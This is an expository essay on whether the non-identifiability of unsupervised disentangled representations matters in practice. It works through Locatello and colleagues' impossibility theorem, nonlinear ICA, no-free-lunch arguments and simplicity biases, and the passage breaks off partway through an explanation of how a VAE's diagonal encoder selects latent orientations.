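# Does non-identifiability matter in practice if training selects among equivalent solutions?

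## Equivalent models and the impossibility theorem

A statistical model is non-identifiable when two different settings of its parameters give exactly the same distribution over the data, so that no amount of data can distinguish between them. Statisticians met this problem decades ago in factor analysis, where they try to explain many measurements with a few hidden quantities. It arose again in machine learning when researchers trained neural networks on unlabelled images and hoped that the networks' internal variables would match the quantities people use to describe a picture, such as an object's position, size or colour. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for a broad class of models the images alone cannot guarantee this match.

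Training returns one of the solutions that fit equally well, and the loss function, architecture, optimizer and random starting point together determine which. How much non-identifiability matters in practice therefore depends on what training selects, and the theorem has less bearing on that than the word "impossible" suggests. Explaining why requires some definitions and a look at the proof.

### Models that fit equally well

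Suppose a program generates images of a white disc on a black background 100 pixels wide. For each image, it draws two numbers independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The first, position, places the centre of the disc between pixel 40 and pixel 60. The second, size, sets the radius between 10 and 30 pixels. Position and size are the factors of variation, the separate quantities from which the program generates the data.

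Someone who has only the images can try to model them in the same two steps. First draw a vector z of latent variables, unobserved quantities that the model uses to explain the data, from a distribution p(z) called the prior. Then draw an image x from a distribution p(x|z), which in modern work a neural network, the decoder, computes from z. Such a two-step recipe is a generative model. Averaging over all values of z gives the distribution of images that the model produces:

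p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

The likelihood of a model is the probability, or probability density, it assigns to the observed data. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the model to make the likelihood as large as possible. With unlimited data, this is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the data distribution to the model's distribution, which is the average of log p_data(x) − log p(x) over the data. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If a coin lands heads 84 per cent of the time, a model that treats it as fair has a KL divergence of about 0.25 nats per toss (a nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms), and a model that gives heads a probability of 84 per cent has a KL divergence of zero.

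The KL divergence compares only distributions of x, so it cannot distinguish models that give x the same distribution but differ in their latent variables. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates this with a simulated coin. A latent variable z is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the coin lands heads whenever z is above zero. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives heads 84 per cent of the time, and so does a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 5. Both models reach a KL divergence of zero, and more tosses would not distinguish them.

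Two models that give the observed data the same distribution, and hence the same likelihood, are observationally equivalent. In the strict sense of the word, a model class is identifiable if observationally equivalent models in it always have the same parameters. Few useful models pass that test, so in practice one asks for agreement up to a stated set of transformations. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, work with transformations of the latent space that change the decoder and leave the distribution of the data as it was. The set of transformations that remain open in this way is the indeterminacy of the model class. Its size depends heavily on the decoder. According to *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025), it consists of rotations when the decoder is linear, as in probabilistic principal component analysis, and of all smooth,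 smoothly invertible deformations of the latent space in a general deep model. (If the prior is held fixed, only the deformations that preserve it remain. As will be seen, that is still an infinite number.)

Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the model, not of any particular method of estimating it. A model class can therefore be unidentifiable even if a given fitting procedure returns one definite answer.

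The goal is to learn a disentangled representation. A representation is a vector r(x) that a trained network computes from an image x, and it is disentangled if each coordinate tracks one factor of variation. In a disentangled representation of the discs, sliding a disc sideways changes one coordinate and enlarging it changes the other. Locatello and colleagues note that the field has no single accepted formal definition of disentanglement, but this intuition is widely shared and is all their theorem requires.

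### Why linear mixtures can be undone

Much of the theory comes from independent component analysis (ICA), a family of methods for recovering independent sources from mixtures of them. Hyvärinen and Oja (1999), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce it with a room in which two people speak at once and two microphones record them. Each recording is a weighted sum of the two voices, x = As, and the listener knows neither the weights A nor the voices s. Surprisingly, assuming that the voices are statistically independent is nearly enough to recover both A and s. Independence means that knowing the value of one voice doesn't help in guessing the value of the other, so their joint density is a product, p(s₁, s₂) = p₁(s₁) p₂(s₂).

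In the disc example, suppose that someone records only the pixels at which the disc's left and right edges lie in each image. The left edge is centre minus radius and the right edge is centre plus radius, so the two measurements are a linear mixture of the two factors. They are uncorrelated, because centre and radius vary equally widely, but they are not independent. The left edge can be as far left as pixel 10 only if the disc has the leftmost centre and the largest radius, and then the right edge must lie at pixel 70.

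Plotting the right edge against the left edge for thousands of discs gives points that fill a square standing on one corner. Moving along one pair of the square's sides changes the disc's position, because both edges shift together, while moving along the other pair changes its size, because the edges move apart. The square's outline therefore reveals the factors. Hyvärinen and Oja make the same observation with a square that mixing turns into a parallelogram whose sides point along the columns of A. They add that looking for the parallelogram's edges would be a very poor method in practice, since it works only for exactly uniform sources.

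A workable method begins by whitening the data, which means transforming them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance. After whitening, only a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, remains unknown. With two sources, the mixing matrix has four entries but the covariances supply only three equations, so finding the rotation angle requires information other than covariance.

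The shape of the distributions can be used to choose the axes. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables usually looks more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so one can search for the axes along which the data look least Gaussian. A common measure is kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean zero and unit variance is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. An equal combination of two independent uniform variables, such as the position of the disc's left edge, has a kurtosis of only −0.6. Rotating the axes from the edges to the centre and radius raises the magnitude from 0.6 to 1.2, and every other direction gives a smaller magnitude.

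The search fails when the sources are Gaussian. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussians is proportional to exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the data by any angle therefore leaves the distribution unchanged, and the new coordinates are still independent and Gaussian. This is the "factor rotation" problem of classical factor analysis, and more data does not solve it.

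Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof that covers both cases. Suppose that an orthogonal matrix A, meaning a rotation or reflection, turns one set of independent components into another. The logarithm of the joint density is then a sum of one-variable functions in both coordinate systems, so all its mixed second derivatives are zero in both. This requires AᵀDA to be diagonal, where D is the diagonal matrix of the second derivatives of the components' log-densities. For non-Gaussian components these second derivatives vary from point to point, and at some point the entries of D are all different. If AᵀDA is diagonal there, A can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. A Gaussian log-density is quadratic, so its second derivative is constant. For standard Gaussians D is a multiple of the identity matrix, so AᵀDA is diagonal for every orthogonal A and the condition does not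 rule any out.

The proof assumes smooth densities, but more general theory from the 1950s also covers sources such as the uniform ones in the disc example. At most one source may be Gaussian. Linear ICA leaves the order, scale and sign of the components undetermined, but these ambiguities rarely cause problems.

### Why nonlinear mixtures cannot

The pixels of an image do not depend linearly on the position and size of a disc, so whole images require the nonlinear version of the problem, x = f(s), where f is smooth and invertible but otherwise arbitrary. This adds some ambiguity that is unavoidable but harmless. If position is independent of radius, it is also independent of area, so independence alone does not determine whether the second coordinate should be the radius or the area. At best, one can recover the sources up to their order and an invertible relabelling of each source's values.

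Even this is too much to hope for. The statistician Georges Darmois published the decisive construction in the early 1950s, and it needs only the two edge measurements. Keep the left edge as the first component. For the second, take the rank of the right edge among all discs that have the same left edge:

g(ξ₁, ξ₂) = P(x₂ < ξ₂ | x₁ = ξ₁)

When the left edge is at pixel 30, the right edge is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 90. A disc of radius 25 has its right edge at 80, so its rank is 0.75. If the same disc slides ten pixels to the left, its right edge is at 70. Discs with a left edge at 20 have right edges between 60 and 80, so its rank drops to 0.50. The ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for every position of the left edge, so the two components, left edge and rank, are independent. Together they also determine the disc completely. This solution fully satisfies independence,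 but sliding the disc changes both components.

Starting from the right edge would have given another solution, and starting from any smooth combination of the two edges yet another. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) call this absurd in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables*, because independence alone would allow any observed variable to count as an independent component. Non-Gaussianity resolves the linear case but does not help here, because nonlinear functions can stretch each component separately to give it any distribution, including that of the true sources.

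Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, generalized this construction. They showed that the problem always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing functions are unrestricted, and how to build parameterized families of them. They also showed that in two dimensions the solution is unique up to a rotation if the mixing function preserves angles (a conformal mapping) and some further assumptions hold. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, distinguish finding independent components from recovering the true sources. The two tasks coincide in the linear case, but in the nonlinear case one can find independent components without making any progress on recovering the sources.

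### The theorem and its construction

Locatello and colleagues carried this result over to the study of disentanglement. Their Theorem 1 concerns a latent vector z with at least two coordinates, whose density is a product of one density per coordinate, p(z) = ∏ p(zᵢ). For every such distribution there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, mapping the support of z (the set of values it can take) onto itself, for which both of the following hold:

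- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point u. A change in any one coordinate of z thus changes every coordinate of f(z). The authors call z and f(z) "completely entangled".
- P(f(z) ≤ u) = P(z ≤ u) for all u in the support. The scrambled vector has exactly the distribution of the original.

The proof builds f explicitly in the paper's appendix. First replace each coordinate by its cumulative probability, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1. Next apply the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, which turns each uniform coordinate into a standard Gaussian one. The cloud of points is now round, and one can multiply it by an orthogonal matrix A without changing its distribution. Finally undo the first two steps. If g stands for the first step and h for the second, the whole map is

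f = g⁻¹ ∘ h⁻¹ ∘ A ∘ h ∘ g

The matrix must not contain a zero, because then some coordinate would not influence some other. Locatello and colleagues obtain infinitely many suitable matrices from a standard family of reflections, but a 45-degree rotation also works and makes the arithmetic simpler.

The discs' position and size are already uniform, so the first step changes nothing. A disc with position 0.84 and size 0.50 has Gaussian values 0.99 and 0, because 84 per cent of a standard Gaussian distribution lies below 0.99 and 50 per cent lies below 0. Rotation by 45 degrees turns (0.99, 0) into (0.70, 0.70), since 0.99 divided by the square root of 2 is 0.70. About 76 per cent of the distribution lies below 0.70, so the new latent variables are 0.76 and 0.76.

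| Position, size | As Gaussian values | After rotation by 45° | New latent variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.84, 0.50 | 0.99, 0 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.76, 0.76 |
| 0.50, 0.84 | 0, 0.99 | −0.70, 0.70 | 0.24, 0.76 |
| 0.84, 0.84 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0, 1.41 | 0.50, 0.92 |

Moving position alone from 0.50 to 0.84 moves both new variables from 0.50 to 0.76. Moving size alone raises one of them and lowers the other. The joint distribution is still the same, and one case of this can be checked by hand. Two independent uniform variables both exceed 0.50 a quarter of the time. The new variables both exceed 0.50 exactly when position is greater than both size and one minus size. On the unit square of positions and sizes, these conditions define the triangle between the centre and the right-hand side, which has an area of one quarter.

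This works because the variables are made Gaussian before they are rotated. Rotating the uniform square directly would have stood it on its corner, as happened with the two edges, and made the variables visibly dependent. Many deep generative models need only the rotation, because their latent variables are already Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that variational autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress data into latent variables and reconstruct the data from them, usually have a Gaussian prior.

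Scrambling the latent variables produces an equivalent model. Model A is the program that made the discs. Model B samples two numbers from the same uniform prior, applies the inverse of f to them, and passes the result to model A's drawing routine. Since f preserves the prior, the routine receives positions and sizes with the same distribution as in model A, so it draws the same images equally often. The two models therefore assign every image the same probability, so they have the same likelihood on any data set and the KL divergence between them is zero.

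Although model B is scrambled, it has a simple interpretation near the middle of its range. It describes a disc by its left and right edges, where A describes it by its centre and radius. For a disc with its centre at 50 and a radius of 20, raising B's first latent variable to 0.84 moves the centre to about 55 and shrinks the radius to about 15. The left edge moves from pixel 30 to 40, and the right edge stays at 70. Raising the second variable instead moves the right edge outwards and leaves the left edge in place. Whoever wrote the program knows which description generated the images, but nobody could work it out from the images themselves.

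A representation that is disentangled for model A is entangled for model B, and vice versa. For example, if one coordinate of r(x) follows position and the other follows size, changing a single latent variable of B changes both coordinates. Locatello and colleagues conclude that any unsupervised method, since it has access only to the images, must learn a representation that is entangled with respect to at least one of the two models.

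They say this is closely related to earlier results on nonlinear ICA, and they consider the explicit construction of completely entangled latent spaces to be new. Gresele and colleagues list the same map, which they call "rotated-Gaussian", and the Darmois construction as the two well-known obstacles to nonlinear ICA.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem makes few assumptions. It requires the latent variables to be independent, but this is less restrictive than it might appear. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result to hold for dependent latent variables. Gresele and colleagues observe that the Darmois construction yields independent components even from dependent sources, so no fixed prior can restore identifiability when the samples are independent.

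The more important condition is that the decoder must be free to absorb f⁻¹. Model B's map from latent variables to edges is nonlinear, and a learner restricted to linear maps would exclude it, so linear ICA does not contradict Theorem 1. Lastly, the data must be separate, unlabelled samples. Time series can fall outside the theorem, as can data with an auxiliary variable such as a class label or a time segment. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) still starts from the impossibility result and uses an auxiliary variable of this kind to recover the sources, up to their order and a relabelling of each one's values.

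"Completely entangled" requires only that every partial derivative be non-zero, however small. A rotation by one degree qualifies, although moving a disc's position from 0.50 to 0.84 then shifts the second new variable only from 0.50 to 0.507, which few people would call entanglement. The theorem also allows the 45-degree rotation, so severe mixing is possible too. But we cannot infer how badly a trained network will mix its factors from the existence of a completely entangled equivalent model.

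More data would not solve this problem, because even infinitely many images would determine only p(x), which is the same for models A and B. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even a simple method such as nearest-neighbour classification converges on the right answer as labelled examples accumulate. Unsupervised disentanglement has no comparable guarantee for arbitrary data sets.

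The order of the theorem's quantifiers also matters. For every method and every generative model of the given type, there is an equivalent model such that the method fails on at least one of the two. This does not imply that the method fails on the model that actually generated the data. The theorem also involves no probabilities, so it does not give a method even odds between A and B, or vanishing odds because there are infinitely many equivalent models.

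Three procedures for the discs show the difference. Each first measures the left and right edges, then returns two independent components that are enough to reconstruct the image.

1. Linear ICA. Given enough images, it returns position and size, up to order, scale and sign, however often one repeats it. If program A made the images, the answer is correct. If program B made them, the images are the same, linear ICA returns position and size again, and the answer is wrong.
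2. The Darmois construction, always starting from the left edge. It too gives the same answer on every repetition, and that answer is wrong for program A.
3. Linear ICA followed by the map f, with an angle of rotation drawn afresh each time. The answer differs from one repetition to the next. Once in a while it will be close to correct, by luck.

Theorem 1 applies equally to all three. It concerns the set of models that fit and does not account for how a procedure picks from that set. Actual training is more like such a procedure than an impartial survey of all the models that fit. It has a loss, which may include terms on which A and B differ even though their likelihoods agree. It also has an architecture, an optimizer and a seed, which fixes the random initialization and the order of the data. The theorem does not show that these leave the outcome to chance. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge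 in their commentary that some models "may naturally converge" to a solution that disentangles the true z instead of f(z).

They conclude that disentanglement requires inductive biases, meaning anything other than fit to the data that makes a learner prefer one solution to another. In a longer account, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) write that biases on the model side must narrow the search to a specific set of solutions, and biases on the data side must ensure that those solutions match the process that generated the images. These requirements are separable, since the Darmois procedure meets the first but not the second. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, name the corresponding properties statistical identifiability, which is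 consistency across training runs, and structural identifiability, which is agreement with the true latent variables.

The theorem thus leaves open whether training an actual network returns the same solution each time, and whether that solution is the true one.

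## The reading that the theorem only demands stated assumptions

One reading of Theorem 1 is that it proves for disentanglement what machine learning researchers have long accepted, that any learner needs an inductive bias to go beyond its data. On this reading, the theorem rules out unsupervised disentanglement only when no assumptions are made. Researchers should therefore state which bias they rely on and test whether it suits their data.

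Locatello and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. They limit the word "impossible" to arbitrary generative models and ask future authors to make the role of bias explicit. But they require a bias on both the model and the data, and a researcher controls only the bias on the model. In linear ICA, the researcher chooses the restriction to linear maps, and anyone can check it in the code. The researcher doesn't choose whether the program that made the discs computes their edges linearly, so an assumption that it does could be false even if the paper states it.

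Hardly anyone disputes that learners need a bias. It is less clear that Theorem 1 is just an example of that need, or that stating and testing the bias is enough to solve the problem.

### Comparison with Wolpert's theorem

The general claim usually rests on the "no free lunch" theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate them in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* with someone who predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. The rule "always predict tasty" makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in another three, and three in the last, so its average error rate is one half. The other 127 rules have the same average, including those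 that always expect the opposite of what has happened so far.

Wolpert proved a general version for supervised learning, in which every algorithm performs equally well on inputs absent from the training data when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible targets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the next label remains a coin toss however many examples one has seen. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that he uses the uniform distribution to compare algorithms, not to describe the world. He adds that a non-uniform world does not by itself justify any particular algorithm, since one must still argue that the algorithm suits the world's actual distribution.

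Theorem 1 contains no average, so objections to the uniform distribution do not affect it. It is closer to a weaker statement that Sterkenburg and Grünwald substitute for Wolpert's: every algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well.

However, the two theorems differ in whether more data can help. If two histories of the oatmeal agree for two days and differ on the third, we can tell from the third breakfast which one is real. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) first shows that several supervised methods approach the best possible classifier as data accumulate, then introduces the no-free-lunch theorem to answer which of them is best. By contrast, programs A and B remain tied no matter how many images they produce.

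This makes the advice to test one's bias harder to follow. We can check a prediction about oatmeal by eating it and find a classifier's mistakes using held-out examples, but no additional image can show that a representation is scrambled. Testing for that requires information from outside the images, such as labels for the factors or knowledge of how the images were made.

### Justification relative to a model

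Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every algorithm with only data as its input has a bias, but deny that this leaves all algorithms equally unjustified. Many standard algorithms take a second input, a model, which represents the bias. Empirical risk minimization, for example, takes a set F of classifiers and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on n training examples. If F is finite, the expected error of this classifier exceeds that of the best one in F by at most

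√(ln|F| / 2n)

With a million classifiers and 10,000 examples, the bound is 2.6 percentage points. It holds for every data distribution, but only relative to F, so the method will not find a good classifier if F contains none.

Identifiability theorems for restricted models offer a similar justification. Linear ICA, for example, recovers the sources if its assumptions hold, but whether they hold for the data at hand is a separate question. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that the choice of model needs its own justification, which may rest on further assumptions, and so on without end. They regard this as the old problem of induction, not a problem specific to machine learning. They also cite the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that every induction needs some assumption, but that Hume confused this with the false claim that every induction needs the same one. Likewise, someone who works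 on discs needs an assumption about discs but doesn't have to defend one about all images.

Deep learning fits this scheme badly. A large network can represent almost any continuous function, so researchers can infer little about the bias from the architecture alone. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches only a tiny part of the space of possible weights. It tends towards solutions that have small weights and that change little when the weights change slightly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that deep learning has no clear separation between the inductive bias and the learning algorithm. This makes it hard for researchers to state their assumptions, because they can publish the architecture, loss and optimizer in full and still not know which of the equivalent solutions these favour.

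### Whether simplicity could choose

Perhaps it would be enough to make a single general assumption, that the simplest explanation is the true one. The usual formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object in some fixed programming language. Almost all long bit strings are complex in this sense, since at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself.

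Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real data are far simpler than this and that neural networks are biased towards simplicity too. They rearranged tables of data, for instance on airline delays, into images and trained small convolutional networks on them. Such networks are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, which is not true of these tables, but they still classified the data well. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to a bias towards simple solutions. They also measured the probabilities that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability fell exponentially with the length of the formula needed to produce the sequence. Even untrained GPT-2 models, with random weights, generated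 simple binary sequences far more often than expected by chance.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of inductive bias. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) likewise answers the theorems with Occam's razor and calls their assumption of an unstructured world absurd. Wolpert replies to such arguments that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about the world, and so is consistent with his theorems. Both sides can be right, because the preference is an assumption and the experiments are good evidence that it suits many kinds of data.

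The problem in Theorem 1 is different because programs A and B produce the same images, so the simplicity of the images cannot favour either. One would have to compare the complexity of the programs themselves, including their latent variables, which does eliminate most scramblings. For example, three factors with ten values each give 1,000 objects, which can be labelled with three-digit codes. Specifying an arbitrary one-to-one assignment of codes to objects takes about 8,530 bits, but specifying one in which each digit stands for one factor takes only about 68 bits. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) states more generally that such compositional assignments have much lower upper bounds on their complexity than typical ones.

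But the equivalent model that causes trouble doesn't have to be typical. Replacing the second digit with the sum of the first two, modulo ten, mixes two factors and takes one line of code. The code for the 45-degree rotation that scrambled the discs is similarly short. Because position and size are uniform, program B also has to convert them to Gaussian values and back, which makes it a few lines longer than A. A strict preference for the shorter program would therefore correctly pick A, but by a small margin that depends on the programming language.

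With Gaussian latent variables, even this margin can disappear. If the first layer of a decoder multiplies the latent vector z by a weight matrix W, we can rotate the latent vector to Az and change the weights to WAᵀ. The output stays the same because WAᵀAz = Wz, and the prior stays the same because the Gaussian has the same spread in every direction. The new decoder has as many layers and weights as the old one. It also has the same sum of squared weights, because a rotation preserves lengths. The two decoders are therefore equally simple by all of these measures. The sum of absolute weights does distinguish them, since it is 2 for the two-by-two identity matrix and 2.83 after a rotation by 45 degrees. But choosing this measure over the sum of squares adds an assumption about which axes matter.

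Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, found the same limit in a related problem, translating between two sets of unpaired examples, such as photographs of horses and of zebras. In their simplest case, a network learns to map one line segment onto another so that uniformly distributed points remain uniform. Infinitely many maps do this, but a network with one hidden layer of two units can express only two of them, one that preserves the order of the points and one that reverses it. Requiring a simple map therefore removes all the ambiguity except that caused by symmetry. Galanti and colleagues plausibly expect near-perfect symmetries to be rare in natural data. But a Gaussian prior has perfect rotational symmetry regardless of the data, because the symmetry comes from the modeller's choice of prior.

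Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a similar failure in inferring what people want from what they do. They explain behaviour by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and may be irrational. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner reverse it back before planning, gives a new pair that predicts exactly the same behaviour and is almost as simple, but attributes the opposite desires to the person. In both problems, one can transform a hidden quantity and undo the transformation before it affects the observations, adding little complexity.

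Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that complexity depends on the language. Translating between two languages changes it by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) shows that minimizing an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity can favour the causal model in settings where the likelihood cannot determine the direction of causal arrows, but the proof covers only some choices of the machine that runs the programs. Simplicity therefore greatly reduces the set of equivalent models, but choosing among the remaining transformations, which add little complexity, requires a more specific assumption.

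### Biases stated in advance

Much of the recent theory supplies such assumptions. Some of it restricts the mixing function and some relies on auxiliary variables such as time segments, a route already met in nonlinear ICA. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, restrict the mixing function f by requiring different factors to change the observation in perpendicular directions:

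(∂f/∂zᵢ) · (∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for all i ≠ j, at every point

They prove that this makes the model identifiable, up to reordering the factors and relabelling each factor's values, if the factors are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and f meets some further conditions.

The requirement correctly distinguishes the discs' position and size from the scrambled latent variables of program B. Increasing the position moves both edges to the right by the same amount, while increasing the size moves them apart by equal amounts, so the two directions are perpendicular everywhere. Program B's variables meet the requirement only at the centre of their range. For a disc with position 0.84 and size 0.50, their directions meet at about 63 degrees.

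Simon and colleagues' result is consistent with Theorem 1, though they present it as a challenge to the impossibility claims. They assume orthogonality, which restricts the decoder and is the kind of bias that Locatello and colleagues asked for. Orthogonality alone does not always identify the factors. For example, a ball's position on a field can be described by its coordinates x and y, or by its distance and angle from a fixed point, and both descriptions satisfy the orthogonality condition. If the factors may be dependent, Simon and colleagues also need to assume that every combination of factor values can occur. This assumption favours x and y on a rectangular field, but would favour distance and angle from the centre on a circular one. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) takes a related approach, with several criteria for how separately the factors must act on the observation and few assumptions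 about the factors' distribution.

In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) instead favour models in which few observed variables depend on each latent variable. They penalize a model for the number of derivatives ∂xᵢ/∂zⱼ that are not zero everywhere. The true process need not be sparse, but the estimated model must have no more dependencies than the true one. Under this condition, and if the mixing is sufficiently nonlinear, they obtain a partial guarantee for any two groups of observed variables. The latent variables that influence both groups stay separate from those that influence only one, and those specific to one group stay separate from those specific to the other. If the pattern of dependencies is also varied enough, every latent variable is identifiable.

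Adding the penalty to three existing methods raised 16 of 18 average disentanglement scores in tests on three sets of images with known factors. Many of the gains, however, were smaller than the variation between seeds.

Two reasonable biases can lead to different descriptions of the same data. Given only the edge measurements, a learner that minimizes the number of dependencies and allows dependent latent variables would describe each disc by its left and right edges, because each measurement then depends on one latent variable rather than on both position and size. Linear ICA would return position and size. (The theorem of Zheng and colleagues does not apply here, because the edges depend linearly on the factors.) A reader who knows the bias can tell which description to expect, but not which is correct.

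### Biases found afterwards

Many successful methods had no stated bias of this kind. People found that they worked and looked for the reason later. Galanti and colleagues suspect that this happened in image translation. They propose that researchers had settled on networks just large enough to match the two sets of images but too small to express the more complicated alternatives. DiscoGAN, a well-known method, used eight or ten layers depending on the data set.

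Nobody can check whether an unstated bias suits new data, which is the objection to relying on one. Suppose a new program specifies each disc by its left edge and its radius. Increasing the radius now moves only the right edge, while increasing the position moves both edges, so the two directions of change are 45 degrees apart. Anyone who knows the program can see before training that the orthogonality assumption is wrong for it. If a network had disentangled the earlier discs for unknown reasons, nobody could tell before training whether those reasons still applied.

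This is an advantage, but it depends on knowing something about the program. Zheng and colleagues admit that the assumptions behind identifiability results can rarely be verified, and that most of the guarantees fail under even mild violations. We cannot use the images alone to confirm an assumption that separates A from B. Stating a bias lets people argue about it more often than it lets them test it decisively.

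Defenders of methods with unstated biases can reply that success is evidence. If a method repeatedly recovers the known factors of many image sets, its bias evidently suits images of that sort, even if no one can describe the bias. Wolpert would answer that past success guarantees nothing without an assumption about future problems. In his example, Professor Smith's search algorithms have usually beaten Professor Jones's, but there are as many possible worlds in which Jones's win from now on as worlds in which Smith's keep winning. This is logically correct, but it applies to every inference from experience, including the inference that a stated bias will keep working, so it gives no reason to prefer stated biases to unstated ones.

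A more practical difficulty is how to judge success. Success has to mean agreement with the true factors, since a high likelihood is not enough, and someone must know those factors to check. If researchers adjust the number of layers until the results look right to them, their own judgement supplies some of the supervision. Success on one data set may also fail to carry over to another. When Locatello and colleagues applied training settings that had worked well on one data set to a different one, the resulting model beat a randomly chosen model only 59.3 per cent of the time.

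A method's success is therefore good evidence about data like those it has been checked on, but weaker evidence about other data. To know how far that success extends, researchers have to find out what the method favours, and the bias is then a stated assumption. This happened with variational autoencoders years after they came into use, when work from 2022 and 2024, cited by Simon and colleagues, traced part of the models' success to the training objective.

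## How a variational autoencoder's loss chooses an orientation

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two neural networks, a decoder and an encoder. The decoder turns a latent vector z into an image, as in the generative models above. The encoder takes an image x and outputs a probability distribution q(z|x) over the latent vectors that might have produced it. The VAE's designers wanted a practical way to fit deep generative models, not a way to separate factors of variation, but VAEs and their variants came to dominate the disentanglement benchmarks. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this success to a simplification of the encoder that most people had adopted to save computation.

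### The objective and the score

The likelihood of a deep generative model is an average over all latent vectors, which is too expensive to compute. VAEs instead maximize a lower bound on the log-likelihood, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). For an image x it is

ELBO(x) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how closely the decoder reconstructs x from a z drawn from the encoder's distribution. If the decoder adds Gaussian noise of fixed variance, this amounts to a squared error. The second term penalizes differences between the encoder's distribution and the prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. In practice the encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each latent variable, and during training zᵢ is sampled as μᵢ + σᵢε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, as *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) explains.

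The same quantity can be written as

ELBO(x) = log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

where p(z|x), the true posterior, is the distribution over latent vectors that follows from the prior and the decoder by Bayes' rule. The ELBO therefore equals the log-likelihood only if the encoder matches the true posterior exactly. Otherwise there is a gap, and its size can differ between models that have the same likelihood.

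The β-VAE multiplies the KL term in the first formula by a constant β, usually greater than 1. This tends to improve disentanglement but make the reconstructions blurrier. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) explains the blur by noting that, with Gaussian decoder noise, a β-VAE is the same as an ordinary VAE that assumes β times as much noise variance in the data.

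The mutual information gap (MIG) is a common score for disentanglement. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. To compute the MIG, find the two latent variables that have the most mutual information with each factor, subtract the smaller amount from the larger, and divide by the factor's entropy, which is its total uncertainty. The MIG is the average of the results over all factors. It is 1 if, for every factor, one latent variable determines the factor and the others carry no information about it. It is 0 if the top two latent variables always tie. The calculation requires the true factors, so the MIG is used for tests on images whose factors are known.

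### Rotations and the diagonal encoder

As shown earlier, applying a rotation U to the latent space of a model with Gaussian latent variables does not change its likelihood if the decoder undoes the rotation. Rolínek and colleagues prove that the ELBO does not change either if the encoder's output is also rotated by U. The encoder's distribution and the true posterior then rotate in the same way, so the KL divergence between them stays the same.

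This result holds only if the model allows the rotated encoder. An encoder that can output a Gaussian with any covariance matrix Σ meets this condition, because rotation only changes Σ to UΣUᵀ. But the standard VAE allows only diagonal covariance matrices, so the noise in different latent variables must be independent. Suppose two latent variables have independent noise with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4. After a 45-degree rotation, the two noises have a correlation of magnitude 0.88, which a diagonal encoder cannot express.

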